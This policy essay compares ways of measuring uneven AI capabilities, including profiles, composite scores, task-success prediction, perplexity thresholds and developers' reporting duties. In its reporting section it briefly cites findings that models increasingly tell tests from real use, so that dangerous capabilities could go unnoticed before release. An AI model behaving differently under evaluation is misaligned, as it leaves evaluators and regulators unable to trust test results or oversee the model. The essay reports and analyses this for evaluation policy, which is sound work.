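The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, designed its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers. The nine indicators cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, object handling, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, ranging from problems that AI has already solved, such as web search, at level 1 to full human ability at level 5.

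According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts rate AI on each scale at the highest level where it performs robustly and reliably. They use formal tests where these exist and their own judgement where they don't. An official can read the description of each level without interpreting test results. The scales are based on human abilities, which change slowly, so they won't go out of date as fast as benchmarks do.

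The OECD rated AI between level 2 and level 3 across the nine scales. The levels are so broad, and the reliability requirement so strict, that the ratings hide most of the unevenness in AI's skills, and someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that those skills are fairly even. The ratings also describe the state of the art across many kinds of AI, so a buyer can't use them to choose between two products. Their main weakness is their age. The experts finished them in November 2024, before the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad and before GPT-5, and the OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

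In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored individual models. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they adapted the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten of these abilities and scored each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
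|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This profile makes GPT-5's unevenness obvious. The model got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which a new employee would need to do on the first morning. The scores are more than a year old, and they depend partly on who did the marking, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to grade by hand rather than providing a fixed set of questions. They also say their test doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate, so a council would still have to work out which of the ten abilities its paperwork requires.

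Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, put different tests on a common scale by measuring how far a model is from the human average. If people average $\mu$ on a test with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a model that scores $x$ gets

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind cap the z-score at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill doesn't dwarf the others. Their example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, the model scored 13.2, which gives $z = 1.99$. On a set of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, it scored 41%, which gives $z = -1.02$. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model was in about the top 3% on the contest and the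 bottom 16% on the puzzles.

The result depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues treated the contestants as experts, but the model would have looked far more exceptional at mathematics if they had compared it with all adults. They used only these two tests, to illustrate a method, so the result is not a full profile of Gemini.

They consider about ten to twenty skill categories manageable for a profile, since fewer might hide important strengths and weaknesses and more would be unwieldy. One European list of professional skills has around 14,000 entries, far too many for a minister to read.

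### Turning a profile back into a number

People who publish a profile usually add a total, which readers will probably remember. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their own total, because a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile. They also weight the skills equally, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

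Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because an ordinary average lets a strong skill make up for a missing one. He combines the ten scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ with a generalised mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where a lower $p$ gives more influence to the weakest skills. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 58 (Fourati's figures differ by a point from those of Hendrycks and colleagues). At $p=0$, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, it gets 16. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and gives 24.

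The score of 16 is less meaningful than it looks because it depends heavily on a number Fourati chose. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory with a tiny positive number. Making that number ten times larger would raise the score by about a quarter. Raising the memory score to 30, as Fourati does for a hypothetical successor to GPT-5, would raise the ordinary average by only three points but would raise the geometric mean from 16 to more than 50.

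Fourati is right that an average can make a system look better than it is, but the best formula depends on how people will use the system. An average is reasonable for a chatbot that people ask unrelated questions, because its weaknesses in one area don't stop them from benefiting from its strengths in another. If a job requires every skill in turn, the weakest one limits the result. An official who is worried about misuse should look at the strongest dangerous skill, because a model can help an attacker even if it is bad at unrelated tasks such as filing.

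Morris and colleagues also offer a single number, the jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's $z$ scores. On the two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an index of 1.50 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has an index of 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret this drop as the model becoming smoother.

Part of that change may come from the tests. The mathematics contest has 15 questions worth one point each, so even a perfect score gives a $z$ of only 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to this limit, but it had plenty of room to improve on the puzzles. Two perfect scores would give an index of 0.47 however uneven the model was, so saturated benchmarks can make a system look more even than it is. A model that is equally bad at everything would also get zero, the best possible score, and the index doesn't identify which skill is weak.

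### Predicting success on a new task

Officials usually want to know whether a system can do a particular job. The most direct attempt to answer this comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A language model applies the rating rules, which makes it practical to rate thousands of questions, and people checked its ratings.

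A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. A reader can predict that the model will probably fail and can also explain why, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They trained a program to predict from the demands whether a model would answer correctly. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the program picked the first as the likelier success 84% of the time, on average, when it had trained on similar questions. This fell to 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing, or knowing only the model's average score, would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues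 published a later version in Nature in April 2026.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the method, claims roughly 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed. That figure may be the same ranking measure, on which predictions for GPT-4o scored 0.88 for familiar tasks in the 2025 version. If it is instead the share of predictions that were correct, it needs a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

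The method's main weakness is that its predictions are worst where officials most need them. On new benchmarks, the figure for o1, an early reasoning model of the kind now standard, fell from 85% to 71%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 88% to 83%. Few of the test questions were very hard, and the method covers only language models, so it can't yet predict whether a robot can handle a light bulb.

Even so, this is probably the most promising of the four approaches for non-experts, because they wouldn't have to read the profile. An official could describe a task and get an estimated chance of success and the demand most likely to cause failure.

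### One number for a legal limit

Lawmakers sometimes need more than a profile. If a law applies only to the most powerful models, somebody has to decide which models those are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Its examples include thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model and the number of people who use it. The report advises lawmakers to keep the option of replacing the measure as well as moving the limit.

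At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

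Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, p_2,\dots,p_N$, its perplexity is

$$(p_1p_2\cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. A computer can calculate perplexity for any text without human graders, and it changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it attractive for setting a limit.

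But perplexity is still an average. If a test has equal amounts of computer code and official letters, a model with a perplexity of 2 on the code and 8 on the letters has an overall perplexity of 4, the same as a model with 4 on both. Whoever chooses the test text therefore decides how much each skill counts, as in the council example.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That seems plausible, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or coding without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could keep improving those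 skills and stay within the rules.

Both companies would be subject to such a limit, so each has an interest in how others measure it. Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but weaker against using it as a trigger that would require a company to run a full set of tests and publish the profile once a model passed a certain value. A poor trigger would still miss some dangerous models, and any company that could game the measure would avoid the tests.

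In the RAND research report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using several imperfect signals rather than one definitive measure. Language models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction, but the recommendation is sensible and compatible with clear legal lines. The researchers also suggest concrete triggers for governments to reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

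A law can also set a separate limit for each dangerous skill and apply when a model passes any of them. A single number loses much less information when it covers one skill, as Epoch AI's index does for hacking, or one kind of work, as METR's time horizon mostly does for software. Lawmakers would then have a clear limit without averaging hacking with unrelated skills.

### What developers must report, and who checks

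Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and they choose much of its content. Morris and colleagues write that people who want to compare models often have to rely on blog posts or inconsistent documents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

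California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators, though they don't have to hire outside evaluators.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to help companies that build on them understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the code also calls for detailed safety reports on the most powerful models. Those reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

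Two voluntary documents deal more directly with the quality of evidence. Under STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological skills, developers should report how they tried to get the best performance from the model and how people did on the same test. Under NIST's risk management framework, organisations should document how far a system's results apply outside the conditions in which they developed it.

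None of these clearly obliges a developer to publish its model's weak results next to its strong ones. SB 53, STREAM and the safety part of the EU code focus on severe risks, so a developer could follow all three without disclosing that its model is bad at office administration. The European duty to explain limitations comes closest, but it doesn't prescribe a profile, and it serves other companies more than the public. *The Benchmark Trap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise asserts that no standard requires developers to disclose how a benchmark's weights differ from those that matter to users.

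Developers may also want to hide high scores on tests of dangerous skills. A company selling a coding assistant wants it to score well on coding, but a low score on a hacking test may let the company release the model with fewer safeguards. When a weak result is reassuring, officials should therefore ask how hard the testers tried to get a strong one. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

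Governments have their own testers, mainly the AI Security Institute in Britain and CAISI in the United States, and the European Commission can evaluate models under the AI Act. Sarma and colleagues want more money for independent testing. They want testers to use questions that developers can't see in advance and to replace them regularly, because models often reach near-top scores on leading benchmarks within two years.

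NIST's face recognition tests are a good precedent for publishing weak results. NIST reports each algorithm's error rates for different groups of people, so a police force can see where a product does badly before buying it. This works because one public body runs the same test on every algorithm. However, the tests cover only companies that submit their software, and Amazon had not. A similar programme for office work would help far more buyers than another overall score, though general-purpose models would be harder to test because people use them for many more things.

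### Would readers understand a profile?

Morris and colleagues expect profiles to help people decide when to trust a system, but they didn't test this with readers. They concede that information about jaggedness might confuse people, and they call for research on how to present it. The OECD had 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education review its indicators. Such a review can catch mistakes in the scales, but it can't show that a minister who reads them will form accurate expectations.

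The experiments on how people judge AI provide indirect and mixed evidence. In one, more than half of the participants learned from repeated feedback to give the AI the hard problems and humans the easy ones. But the bids for the diagram-drawing tool suggest that people adjust too little to a success rate, so readers may take a 40 in a profile less seriously than they should.

Readers also have to work out which row of the profile applies to their task. Drafting a reply to an angry resident might count as writing, administration or social skill, and the same model could be good at one and poor at another. Even a clear label such as "reasoning" can mislead. Microsoft notes that a model may score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the second is much harder. A profile with one row for reasoning would hide that difference, just as an overall score hides the difference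 between coding and administration.

Turobov suggests a core set of tests for political work, with optional modules for particular countries and institutions. As an example of the need for these, he asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess Britain's compensation scheme for people given infected blood. It recommended sending the regulations back for revision, mainly on procedural grounds, a recommendation he considered outside the realm of sensible politics. The example shows one failure on one question, without a reported number of attempts or a human baseline, so it is weak support for his conclusion. But local modules fit Gans's point that each organisation has its own mix of tasks.

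An organisation can also run its own small test. If the council tried the model on 50 randomly chosen administrative tasks and it succeeded at 20, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish two similar products, but it would easily show the gap between 40% and 87%. The council's staff would also know exactly what kind of work was tested, which they might not know from a published profile.

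A direct test of profiles would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give some officials an overall score, others a profile, and others a forecast for each task, then ask them all to estimate the model's chance of success on work they know. Comparing these estimates with the model's results would measure calibration, or how closely people's confidence matches the model's success rate. An official who had only the score of 87 and applied it to administration would be 47 points too optimistic. The tasks should include some that don't fit neatly into any category, because councils do a lot of that work.
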